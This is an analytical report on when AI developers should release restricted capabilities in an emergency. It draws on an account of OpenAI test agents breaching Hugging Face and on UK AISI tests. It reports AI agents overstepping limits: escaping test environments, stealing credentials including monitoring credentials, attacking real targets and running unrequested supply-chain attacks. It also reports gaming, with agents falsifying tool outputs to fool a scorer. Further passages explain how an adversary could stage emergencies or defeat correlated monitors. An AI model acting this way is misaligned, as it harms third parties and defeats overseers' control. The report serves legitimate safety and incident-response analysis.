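The blocked models were a capability reserve in the strict sense. They could presumably have read the attack logs, but misuse safeguards prevented this, and only their providers could have loosened those safeguards for a customer under attack. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and its disclosure mentions no request for an exception. After a filter blocked the work, the team found another model. The providers may never have considered an exception, since they had no particular reason to think that a blocked request for exploit analysis came from a victim.

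OpenAI later released this kind of reserve to Hugging Face. By 21 July it had brought the company into its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models for security work. This was about a day after the two companies connected their investigations and eight days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. Conditions for a quick decision were unusually good, because OpenAI's own agents had caused the breach and the two security teams were already talking.

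Before the attack, OpenAI also ran AI monitors that read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not extended them to these hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate what the monitors would have caught at the time, since OpenAI had by then studied the incident and improved their ability to spot such behaviour. The monitors do not count as a reserve under the definition used here, because no safety rule had kept them off the tests. OpenAI's power to stop the tests does not count either, though OpenAI had it throughout and would have prevented the attack if the on-call staff had used it on 27 June.

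Meanwhile, the rogue agents had fewer restrictions, because OpenAI had reduced refusals and removed classifiers on its own models to test their full ability. The agents then used that ability in the attack. If a developer keeps an unrestricted version for testing, a rogue AI could again use the reserved capability before any defender can.

The lockout may have done Hugging Face little harm. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites reporting that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If the blocked models were of that class, Hugging Face mostly lost the time it spent on failed attempts and on switching. The loss would have been far larger if no open model had come close, or if Hugging Face had lacked the computers to run one. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) adds that a US ban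 on Chinese models, which some policymakers favour, would have left an American company with only the models that had refused.

People drew different lessons from the episode. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advised having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own machines before an incident. Both positions are consistent with the fact that the safeguards got in the way. Whether that justifies removing them for everyone depends on how many attackers they also stop. The attack on Hugging Face provides no evidence about that, because the attackers had no such safeguards to get past.

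### How long each stage takes

How long detection took depends on the starting date. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after its agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, but the first signs were much older. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as a series of signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI took 23 days to understand what its agents had done if 27 June counts as the first sign, and nearly eight weeks if late May does.

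Hugging Face did better, with the agents' access ending less than two and a half days after the first secret leaked. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack for the Cloud Security Alliance, writes for the security training institute SANS that the agents' early probing showed up as many weak signals, each too faint to escalate. A lower threshold would have caught the agents sooner but caused more false alarms.

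An AI that tried to hide from people would probably take longer to find. These agents did tamper with records, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts. But where the agents' written reasoning showed a motive, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they made little effort to deceive human investigators.

OpenAI took about a day to attribute the attack once it had its alert, and Hugging Face took a week after expelling the agents. Hugging Face had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and OpenAI had the stolen credentials. The breach was public from 16 July and OpenAI asked about it on 17 July, but nobody connected the two pieces of evidence until 20 July. That day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that the company believed it had caught the attack before the people behind it became involved,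 which assumes a human attacker.

Explaining why an AI misbehaved takes longer than identifying the AI. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Defenders can start fighting back without a full explanation, but the developer needs some of it to judge whether its other models, including those held in reserve, share the fault.

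People fell behind machines most visibly at the decision stage. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

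OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This one-hour process would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where more than 11 hours passed between the first leaked secret and the first command on a server. The agents averaged about 160 recorded actions an hour over the whole log, so a defender who started an hour late would be roughly 160 actions behind.

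In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. They concluded that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise sound control useless, and they questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring lag is adequate given how fast AI agents act. They also found that the published frameworks name someone who may expand a model's deployment but nobody who may reduce it. If company practice matches the documents, a company could decide to release a reserved capability faster than it could decide to stop a misbehaving model.

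These timings are all for decisions to stop an AI. There is hardly any track record for decisions to unlock one in an emergency, and a government may have a say in them. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got around Fable's cyber safeguards, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol at first. If an incumbent needed official clearance to widen access, the wait for clearance would add to the time it took to make its own decision.

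Detection and attribution depend on the rogue AI and on how closely people are watching, so they take equally long whatever the incumbent holds in reserve. How long the other stages take depends on the kind of reserve. In the table, "documented" means a company has published dates relevant to the estimate, usually from a single case. The other estimates are guesses.

| Kind of reserve | Decision | Technical release | Integration |
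|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities behind refusals and classifiers | Guess: hours for a known customer, days for a stranger | Documented once: about a day, for Hugging Face's access to OpenAI's programme | Documented without exact timings: hours, for Hugging Face's log analysis on a different model |
| Tools, network access and autonomy | Guess: hours on the developer's own systems, weeks if other owners must agree | Guess: minutes to hours | Guess: days to weeks, as few teams have practised |
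| Specialised training | Guess: days | Partly documented: about two months from Astra's launch to GPT-6 Cyber | Guess: days, for teams that already use the base model |
| Computing power that serves customers | Guess: hours to days | Partly documented: three days for OpenAI to shut down one model family's work | Guess: days |
| Training that never took place | Partly documented: up to 39 days before OpenAI restarted its largest run | Guess: months | Guess: weeks |

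Some of the documented figures are rough. OpenAI may have started training GPT-6 Cyber well before Astra's launch, or finished it well before announcing it, so the two-month gap between the products could differ greatly from the time an emergency version would take. The figure for computing power comes from the shutdown of the internal model behind the attack. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work on that model's family, then found one more copy running on 29 July. A company clearing customer work from its chips might be faster, since it knows where its products run.

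The work of putting a newly available model to use is easy to underestimate. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because scattered benchmark code looked the same as real rootkits (tools that hide an intruder's presence). A stronger model might have distinguished some of the benchmark code from rootkits, but someone would still have had to trust its answer or rebuild the machines. Data security is another obstacle. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, which kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, on its own machines. If a provider had lifted its safeguards that afternoon, Hugging Face would still have had to decide whether to send live credentials to another company during a breach.

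### How soon halted work resumes

If part of the reserve is work that the developer has stopped, mobilisation time includes the time to restart it. OpenAI stopped and restarted work twice in the summer of 2026. After Artifactory crashed, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. A company can restart this quickly when it thinks it has found and fixed the fault. But OpenAI had closed the route it knew about without understanding what the message board meant, and the agents found another way out within about a day.

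The second restart took weeks. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July, and paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August it reported that some research was slowly resuming under new controls, but its largest planned run was still on hold pending smaller training runs and tests of its safeguards. It restarted that run on 28 August, 39 days after tracing the attack to its own agents. The hold on that run may have been shorter, since it could have begun after 20 July.

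Most of those weeks probably went into the new isolation and monitoring controls, which OpenAI says took substantial engineering effort. In an emergency, an incumbent could skip such work and restart within days, as OpenAI did in early July, but it would be running its most capable models without the protections the halt was meant to provide. The restarted run would also be of no use until training had progressed and someone had tested the result.

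The internal OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face has broken into a live company, and few stored models have such strong proof of ability. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Decrypting the weights and preparing somewhere safe to run the model might take only days, but there would be little reason to trust it to counter a rogue AI.

### What a delay costs

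Suppose a rogue AI's resources double every *d* days, and the reserve multiplies the defender's strength by *k* as soon as it arrives. After a delay of *D* days, the rogue's resources have grown by a factor of 2^(*D*/*d*), so the ratio of the defender's strength to the rogue's is *k* / 2^(*D*/*d*) times what it was at the start. The defender is therefore stronger relative to the rogue than at the start only if *D* is less than *d* × log2(*k*).

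If a reserve makes the defender eight times stronger (*k* = 8) and a rogue doubles every four days (*d* = 4), both illustrative values, the rogue's growth cancels the gain after three doublings, or 12 days. Nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July and OpenAI's finding on 20 July. In that time, such a rogue would grow by a factor of about 4.8, reducing the defender's gain from 8 to about 1.7.

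The next table applies the same *k* and *d* to other delays from the summer of 2026.

| Delay | Example | Growth of the rogue | Defender's relative strength compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 days | First leaked secret to Hugging Face's cut-off | 1.5 times | 5.3 times |
| 9 days | Start of the attack to OpenAI's finding | 4.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 days | Break-even point | 8 times | 1.0 |
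| 23 days | Alert of 27 June to OpenAI's finding | 54 times | 0.15 |
| 39 days | OpenAI's finding to the restart of its largest run | 861 times | 0.01 |

A late release can still be worthwhile. On day 23, a defender who uses the reserve is eight times stronger than one who does not, though both are worse off than on day 0. The formula gives the longest delay the reserve can make up for. An incumbent that started level would fall behind after a longer delay, but one that began with a thousandfold lead, like the developer in the worked example of the escaped agent, would still be ahead.

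A bigger reserve adds little time. Doubling *k* from 8 to 16 moves the limit from 12 days to 16, and raising it to 64 moves the limit only to 24. Slowing the rogue helps much more, since doubling *d* doubles the limit. An incumbent that could persuade hosting companies to shut down suspicious accounts quickly might gain more from that than from a stronger model. If *k* is close to 1, the limit is close to zero. So if GLM-5.2 was about as good at reading attack logs as the hosted models that refused, those models' abilities were close to useless as a reserve for that job, however quickly somebody released them.

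The calculation assumes that the defender does not grow during the delay. If the defender's resources double every 20 days and the rogue's double every four, the rogue's strength relative to the defender doubles every five days (1/4 − 1/20 = 1/5). The limit for an eightfold reserve then rises to 15 days, and a nine-day delay leaves a gain of 2.3 times. The calculation also assumes that the whole reserve arrives at once and works on the job at hand, and that the outcome depends only on relative strength.

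Steady doubling is the shakiest assumption. A rogue AI might grow quickly on poorly guarded machines and stall when it runs out of them, in which case the formula overstates how much is lost by waiting. Its growth could also jump when it breaks into a data centre. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't help in choosing *d*, because the number of agents rose when OpenAI's tests launched new batches and fell when many runs ended. The formula also doesn't cover irreversible harm. A 12-day limit would be meaningless if an AI could destroy something vital within 13 hours, the time these agents needed to go from one container to control of several clusters.

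### What has changed for incident responders

Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly tried to move the decision stage ahead of any emergency. They have vetted defenders in advance through Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program and widened what those customers may use. Of these changes, Anthropic's Defense Access tier matters most to a company under attack, because it covers the kind of work that the hosted models refused to do for Hugging Face.

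These programmes could cut the decision and release stages from days to almost nothing for a company that has already enrolled. A company that applies in the middle of an attack still has to wait for approval, and smaller organisations seem the least likely to have enrolled beforehand. They may benefit more from looser filters on ordinary products such as Fable 5.2. But looser filters may still block a log full of live exploit code, and neither company has published a test that replays an incident like Hugging Face's against its current filters.

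Lee is sceptical of relying on a provider's goodwill: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He advises testing an open-weight model with strong security skills before an attack. The post-mortem he helped write also recommends authorising named people in advance to shut down AI agents, and setting up decoy credentials and servers, because agents struggle to tell them from real ones. Delangue makes a similar case for open models, which he says let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on such models, but his point about permission is sound and applies to any reserve that a defender does not control.

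OpenAI has also changed its own emergency procedures. Besides the 30-minute rule, it is building tools to halt tests company-wide by type of task or agent, working towards monitors that shut down severe cases automatically, and writing down who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. These changes should speed up detection and make it easier to stop OpenAI's own models. They would do much less for a defender facing an AI that somebody else had let loose, who would still need to have signed up for access or have their own model.

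## How to tell that an emergency is real

A trigger is the event or finding that permits an incumbent to lift its safety restrictions. If the trigger is too strict, the incumbent may be unable to use its reserve in a real emergency, but if it is too loose, the incumbent will release the reserve on a false alarm. It would then give up its protections for no benefit, possibly because somebody tricked it.

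### What a trigger has to establish

An alarm usually shows only that something odd is happening on a network. To justify lifting restrictions, the incumbent needs evidence that an AI system is out of control and that restricted tools cannot stop it. It also needs evidence of whose system it is and how capable the system is.

Loss of control is hard to see from outside, because an AI acting on its own may send the same traffic as one following a criminal's orders. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach, it knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not which model ran them. It could not tell whether somebody had tricked a hosted model past its safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven warning signs, including deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without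 authorisation. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* later identified at least two of them in the attack. By then the institute could draw on OpenAI's account of what the agents had been trying to do, which Hugging Face did not have that weekend.

It matters who owns the rogue system because the owner can stop it at its source and explain what it was doing. The owner may also be the developer that is about to release a model in response, in which case that model could have the same fault as the rogue.

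The rogue's capability determines how much capability the incumbent needs to release. The best information usually comes from the rogue's own developer. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection currently relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders, and that models may behave differently in tests. A modified open-weight model may have no test results at all.

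The incumbent must also show that restricted tools are not enough. They probably were enough at Hugging Face, since the company shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and analysed the attack with a model that anyone could download. The surest way to find out is to try restricted tools first, but that uses up mobilisation time. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, which runs from 0 to 5, lists ineffective corrective measures only at level 5, alongside large-scale harm and few remaining ways to contain it. An incumbent that waited for level 5 would probably release its reserve too late. To avoid that delay, it could test restricted tools before an emergency, in drills where defenders use them against a simulated rogue.

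If the incumbent is 80% sure of each of the four points, and its doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four hold is only 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But not every release requires all four. Helping a hospital analyse malware takes little more than knowing that the hospital is under attack, whereas launching a hunter/killer AI would require strong evidence on every point.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

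RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how officials would respond to an attack when they do not know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security crises, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

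In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. Nobody knows what the agents want.

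The four runs had 50 players in total. Seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, while the third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China to help lock down networks quickly. They considered these responses incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

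The players therefore wanted a fast way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many noted that the people with the necessary skills work mainly at private companies, so the government might have to rely on AI developers. Those developers could include the incumbent that wants permission to lift its safety restrictions, or the company whose AI escaped.

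Players also identified "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In every run, some players argued that the country would need AI-enabled cyber defence and wanted plans to develop and deploy it quickly.

The exercise shows how much officials would want to know who was responsible. It doesn't test how well they could find out, because the organisers told them in the second turn. The findings also rest on notes from discussions among a few people. RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly, which would show whether better evidence changes their decisions.

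### Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgement

An incumbent can write its emergency trigger in advance or leave people to judge each case. A written trigger reduces argument during a crisis and is harder for a frightened or self-interested leader to bend. But Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response. The closest written triggers are in laws that require developers to report AI incidents.

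In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined such laws and tested their own eight-part set of criteria on ten incidents. They found that many legal triggers apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A rogue AI that was quietly copying itself might cause none of these until it was too strong to stop. Gomez and colleagues propose that some events, including loss of developer control, should always count, just as the World Health Organization requires countries to report any case of smallpox.

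Numerical thresholds can also miss serious cases. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The 26 deaths in RAND's scenario would not meet it unless there were also enough injuries or property damage. Vague thresholds, though, are hard to apply. The EU's AI Act counts certain breaches of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents, but a developer would have to work out which signs in its own data amount to a breach.

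Many rules also assess each incident separately. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a root cause within a set period, as EU rules already require of financial firms. In OpenAI's case, that would probably have joined the agents' misuse of Artifactory in late May, the alert of 27 June and the crash of 4 July into one worsening case. But grouping does not fully solve the problem. In the researchers' own test, the incident involving an autonomous agent's misalignment led only to an alert, the middle of three possible outcomes.

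A sensitive trigger suits reporting, because an unnecessary report does little harm. But a false alarm that lifts safety restrictions could put a dangerous capability into the wrong hands, so a developer that used the same trigger to release its reserve would do so too readily. A trigger that was always satisfied, such as "an uncontrolled AI exists somewhere", would amount to having no restrictions.

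People who judge each case can respond to unforeseen events, but they can be slow and may lack the information they need. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They could not assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer. They also had a reason to play the problem down, since acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

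Staff can also misjudge a correct alarm. The alert on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program probes many machines for ways to connect to them, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. A written rule to stop a test after any unauthorised movement between machines would have overridden their decision.

An incumbent could use a written trigger to start an investigation with a deadline, and leave people to decide whether to release any reserved capability. It could then respond to early signs without treating every one as proof of an emergency.

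### The arithmetic of false alarms

Real emergencies are rare, so even a good monitor mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a real emergency has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given day, or about 3.6% in a year. A monitor catches 95% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. The chance that an alarm is real is

*P* = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

where *p* is the daily chance of an emergency, *s* is the share of emergencies the monitor catches and *q* is the false-alarm rate. Here *P* is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or about 0.94%.

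Suppose that in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, there is on average one real emergency, which the monitor will probably catch, and about 100 false alarms. An incumbent that lifted its restrictions at every alarm would do so without cause three or four times a year.

A second monitor with the same rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would go off on only one of the 100 false alarms but on most real emergencies. When both go off, there is about a 47% chance that the emergency is real. If a third independent monitor also goes off, the chance is about 99%. The table shows how much these results depend on how common emergencies are.

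| Daily chance of a real emergency | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Three independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 47% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the answer depends on what counts as an emergency. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. If any such break-in counts, 1 in 100 may be about right for 2026. If an emergency has to involve an AI that restricted tools cannot stop, emergencies are much rarer, and a single alarm is much weaker evidence of one.

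Catching every real emergency would raise the chance that an emergency is real after one alarm only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%. Axelsson (1999) likewise argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate limits how useful systems that detect hackers can be. In a later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he warned that the required rate may in some cases be too low to achieve.

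Watching more systems causes the same problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that a flag becomes unreliable when the expected number of false flags far exceeds the expected number of true ones. A company that runs 10,000 agents a day, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each, will flag about 100 harmless agents daily. If one agent really is rogue, it will be hard to pick out from them.

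Requiring several alarms also makes an incumbent more likely to miss a real emergency. Three monitors that each catch 95% of emergencies will all catch the same one only 86% of the time, so an incumbent that waited for all three would miss about one emergency in seven. If it acted on any two of the three, it would miss fewer than one in a hundred, but the chance that the emergency was real would fall to about 25%. That might justify giving vetted defenders more help with log analysis, but not releasing a hunter/killer AI.

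### Why several checks may fail together

The calculation for two and three monitors holds only if their mistakes are unrelated. Two monitors that read the same log will often misread it in the same way. If the second goes off on half of the first one's false alarms instead of 1% of them, the chance that the emergency is real when both go off falls from 47% to about 1.8%.

A capable adversary makes this much worse, because it can cause the mistakes deliberately. Suppose that on 1 day in 1,000 an adversary sets off all three monitors when there is no emergency. The chance that three alarms indicate a real emergency then falls from 99% to about 8%. Adding monitors that the same adversary can reach would not raise that chance above about 9%, since it would set those off as well. Even if such deception were as rare as a real emergency, at 1 day in 10,000, three alarms would mean only about a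 46% chance of a real one. The adversary could also silence the monitors, so a day without alarms would be weak evidence that there is no emergency.

OpenAI's agents came close to having this kind of influence when they read the credentials for the company's monitoring tool. Earlier, agents tricked Artifactory into storing their own program image under a trusted image's name, so any machine requesting the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. If several monitors had installed their software from that store, one substitution could have compromised all of them. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls and assumes models may attack the controls themselves.

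Agents also falsified some of the records that a check would read. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, although by 13 July the agents had not found a way to alter past entries. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning would have caught what a monitor of commands missed, but only because the agents seemed uninterested in disguising that reasoning.

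Records held by different organisations are harder to falsify together. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations partly because the same outside storage account appeared in both. But these agents had broken into both companies, and a more deceptive group might have planted matching evidence in each. The incumbent should look for evidence that the suspected AI could not have reached, such as traffic records from an unrelated network operator, logs on write-once storage, or an engineer's in-person inspection of the machine.

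### Staged emergencies

An adversary who wants safety restrictions lifted can fake convincing signs of a rogue AI, which is easier than building one.

A rogue AI inside the incumbent's network might plant evidence of an intruder so that its developer gives it internet access to hunt for one. OpenAI's agents had some of the skills this would take, though their known motive was to fool a scorer.

A hostile state might stage an emergency so that the incumbent runs its strongest model on outside machines, where spies could study or steal it. A state could also disguise its own cyberattack as the work of a rogue AI. RAND's players would have sought China's cooperation against a rogue AI but prepared to confront China if it was responsible, so a state that disguised its attack successfully could receive cooperation instead of retaliation. A rogue AI could benefit from making its attack look like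 a country's, because the governments best placed to stop it together would be preparing to fight each other.

Ordinary users can easily claim an emergency. A user who wants attack code may say that hackers are inside a hospital's network and there is no time to check.

If a fixed trigger is published, anyone staging an emergency can learn from it what to fake. Keeping the details secret makes that harder, but then outsiders cannot check whether the incumbent is following its own rule. An adversary could also create urgency by following one staged attack with hints of another, since RAND's players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

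The no-regret measures that RAND's players identified are useful partly because an adversary gains little by faking an emergency to provoke them. Strengthening a power company's defences or isolating a suspect data centre causes some disruption, but it does not give the adversary a more capable AI. An incumbent can take these steps while it is still checking whether the emergency is real.

### Why a hosted model cannot verify a claim of emergency

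A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and its only evidence of an emergency is usually what arrives in the conversation. A defender and a liar can type the same words and attach the same files. If a message is equally likely to come from either, it does not change the odds that the emergency is real, however detailed it is.

Attack logs do not solve this, because the attacker could have supplied the same commands as Hugging Face from its own records.

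Letting the model search the web helps only a little. Hugging Face analysed the attack before it announced the breach on 16 July, so a model that searched for confirmation during the analysis would have found nothing and wrongly concluded that the story was false. After the announcement, a search would have confirmed the breach but not that the user worked for Hugging Face.

A hosted model also answers many people at once, and if a particular wording persuades it to drop its refusals, others will copy that wording. Suppose 1,000 users a day claim an emergency and one of them is telling the truth. A model that believed them all would help that one defender and 999 people whose claims were false. The models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused more often when users explained their authorisation. This makes some sense because such claims are easy to make, but it also penalises honest defenders.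 The section "Who may authorise the lifting of restrictions" covers whether an AI may ever judge an emergency itself, but a model that sees only a conversation lacks the evidence to do so.

Unlike the model, the provider's staff can call a number they already had on file, confirm the incident with a national cybersecurity agency, or ask for access to the affected system. Programmes such as Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program establish beforehand who a customer is, but they cannot show that the customer is under attack or that the person using the account is the customer. A rogue AI could obtain a vetted defender's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did with those of Hugging Face users.

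The provider therefore needs to confirm an emergency through a channel separate from the account used to ask for help. Players in one of RAND's runs doubted that ordinary telecommunications would be reliable by the second turn and wanted a secure alternative. A provider and its vetted defenders would have to set up the channel before an attack, because a phone number sent during the crisis could come from the attacker.

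## Whether lifting restrictions recreates the danger they guard against

Developers restrict their models because users may be malicious and because the models themselves may take unauthorised actions. OpenAI, for example, describes both as routes to severe harm from Astra. In an emergency, a provider can do a lot to verify the user, such as calling a phone number already on file to confirm that a hospital is under attack and that the person asking for help works there. But the emergency provides almost no evidence about whether the model being unlocked will keep to its instructions.

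### What an emergency reveals about the user and the model

Once a provider has confirmed that an organisation is under attack and that the request really comes from it, most of the reason for misuse safeguards is gone, and the provider can lift them for that customer at modest risk. The remaining risk is that an impostor, a thief with a stolen account or a dishonest employee has got through the provider's checks.

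That chance depends heavily on who is allowed to ask. In the earlier example, where only one of 1,000 daily emergency claims is true, a check that wrongly passes one impostor in 100 would let in about ten impostors a day along with the one defender. If the provider takes emergency requests only from customers it has already vetted, it might get five claims a day, four of them false. The same check would then let in an impostor about once every 25 days.

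The harm an impostor could do also depends on what he could get elsewhere. In a summary of its work, the UK AI Security Institute reports that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An impostor who reaches an unlocked model therefore gains a useful lead of a few months over what he could download, but not a new kind of capability.

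Developers use misalignment safeguards because they can't be sure their model is reliable, and news of a rogue AI elsewhere is poor evidence about whether it is. Such news should change a developer's confidence in its own model only if the news is more or less likely when that model is reliable than when it is not. An AI escaping from an unrelated company is about equally likely in both cases. A developer that was 90% confident in its model the day before should therefore still be 90% confident the day after, although the emergency has made the model more useful.

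If the rogue AI came from the same developer or from similar training methods, the developer should become less confident that its own model is reliable, just when it most wants to use it. Suppose an escape like this one is four times as likely if those methods produce unreliable models as it is if they produce reliable ones. A developer that was 90% confident in its model should then be only 69% confident, because the odds that the model is reliable fall from 9:1 to 9:4.

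### What unlocked models did in AISI's tests

AISI has the most direct evidence of how models behave with safeguards off. Its testers meant no harm, so malicious use cannot explain anything the models did beyond their instructions.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not get its first alert until 28 July, when it ended every run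 within an hour.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21% of AISI's 43 Mythos runs and 3% of its 35 Sol runs included at least one such action. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The Mythos figure probably overstates how often the behaviour arose independently, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort in which one agent left accounts and instructions in public and later agents found and used them.

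People disagree about how surprising this was. Willison found it entirely unsurprising, given that AISI had provided internet access and disabled the classifiers. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI accepts that its set-up contributed, and says a faulty prompt led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. But the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent strayed despite having everything it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

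Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a later AISI test in an isolated environment without internet access. AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task and left the classifiers off. It measured how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other systems rely on. Such software was outside the scope of the test, and nobody had asked for the attack. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets, sometimes on the grounds that the attack was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it.

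Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In an emergency, a rule that a person must approve each step doesn't protect anyone if that person is too busy to answer and a machine answers instead.

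Neither test shows how often this behaviour would occur in ordinary use. AISI chose conditions likely to bring it out, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of the Astra result, meaning that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were fake. This could have raised or lowered the rate, since a model might attack more freely when it thinks nothing is real, or behave better when it suspects a test. The models were also pursuing the task that AISI had set them, so the tests are evidence that unlocked models overstep limits to finish a job, but not that they want to escape or gain power.

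Similar doubts apply to four incidents that Anthropic found in its own cyber evaluations. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. A model that knew its targets were real might have been more careful, and an incumbent in an emergency would presumably tell its model the truth. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. That suggests the behaviour was rare, although one Claude model was judging the work of others.

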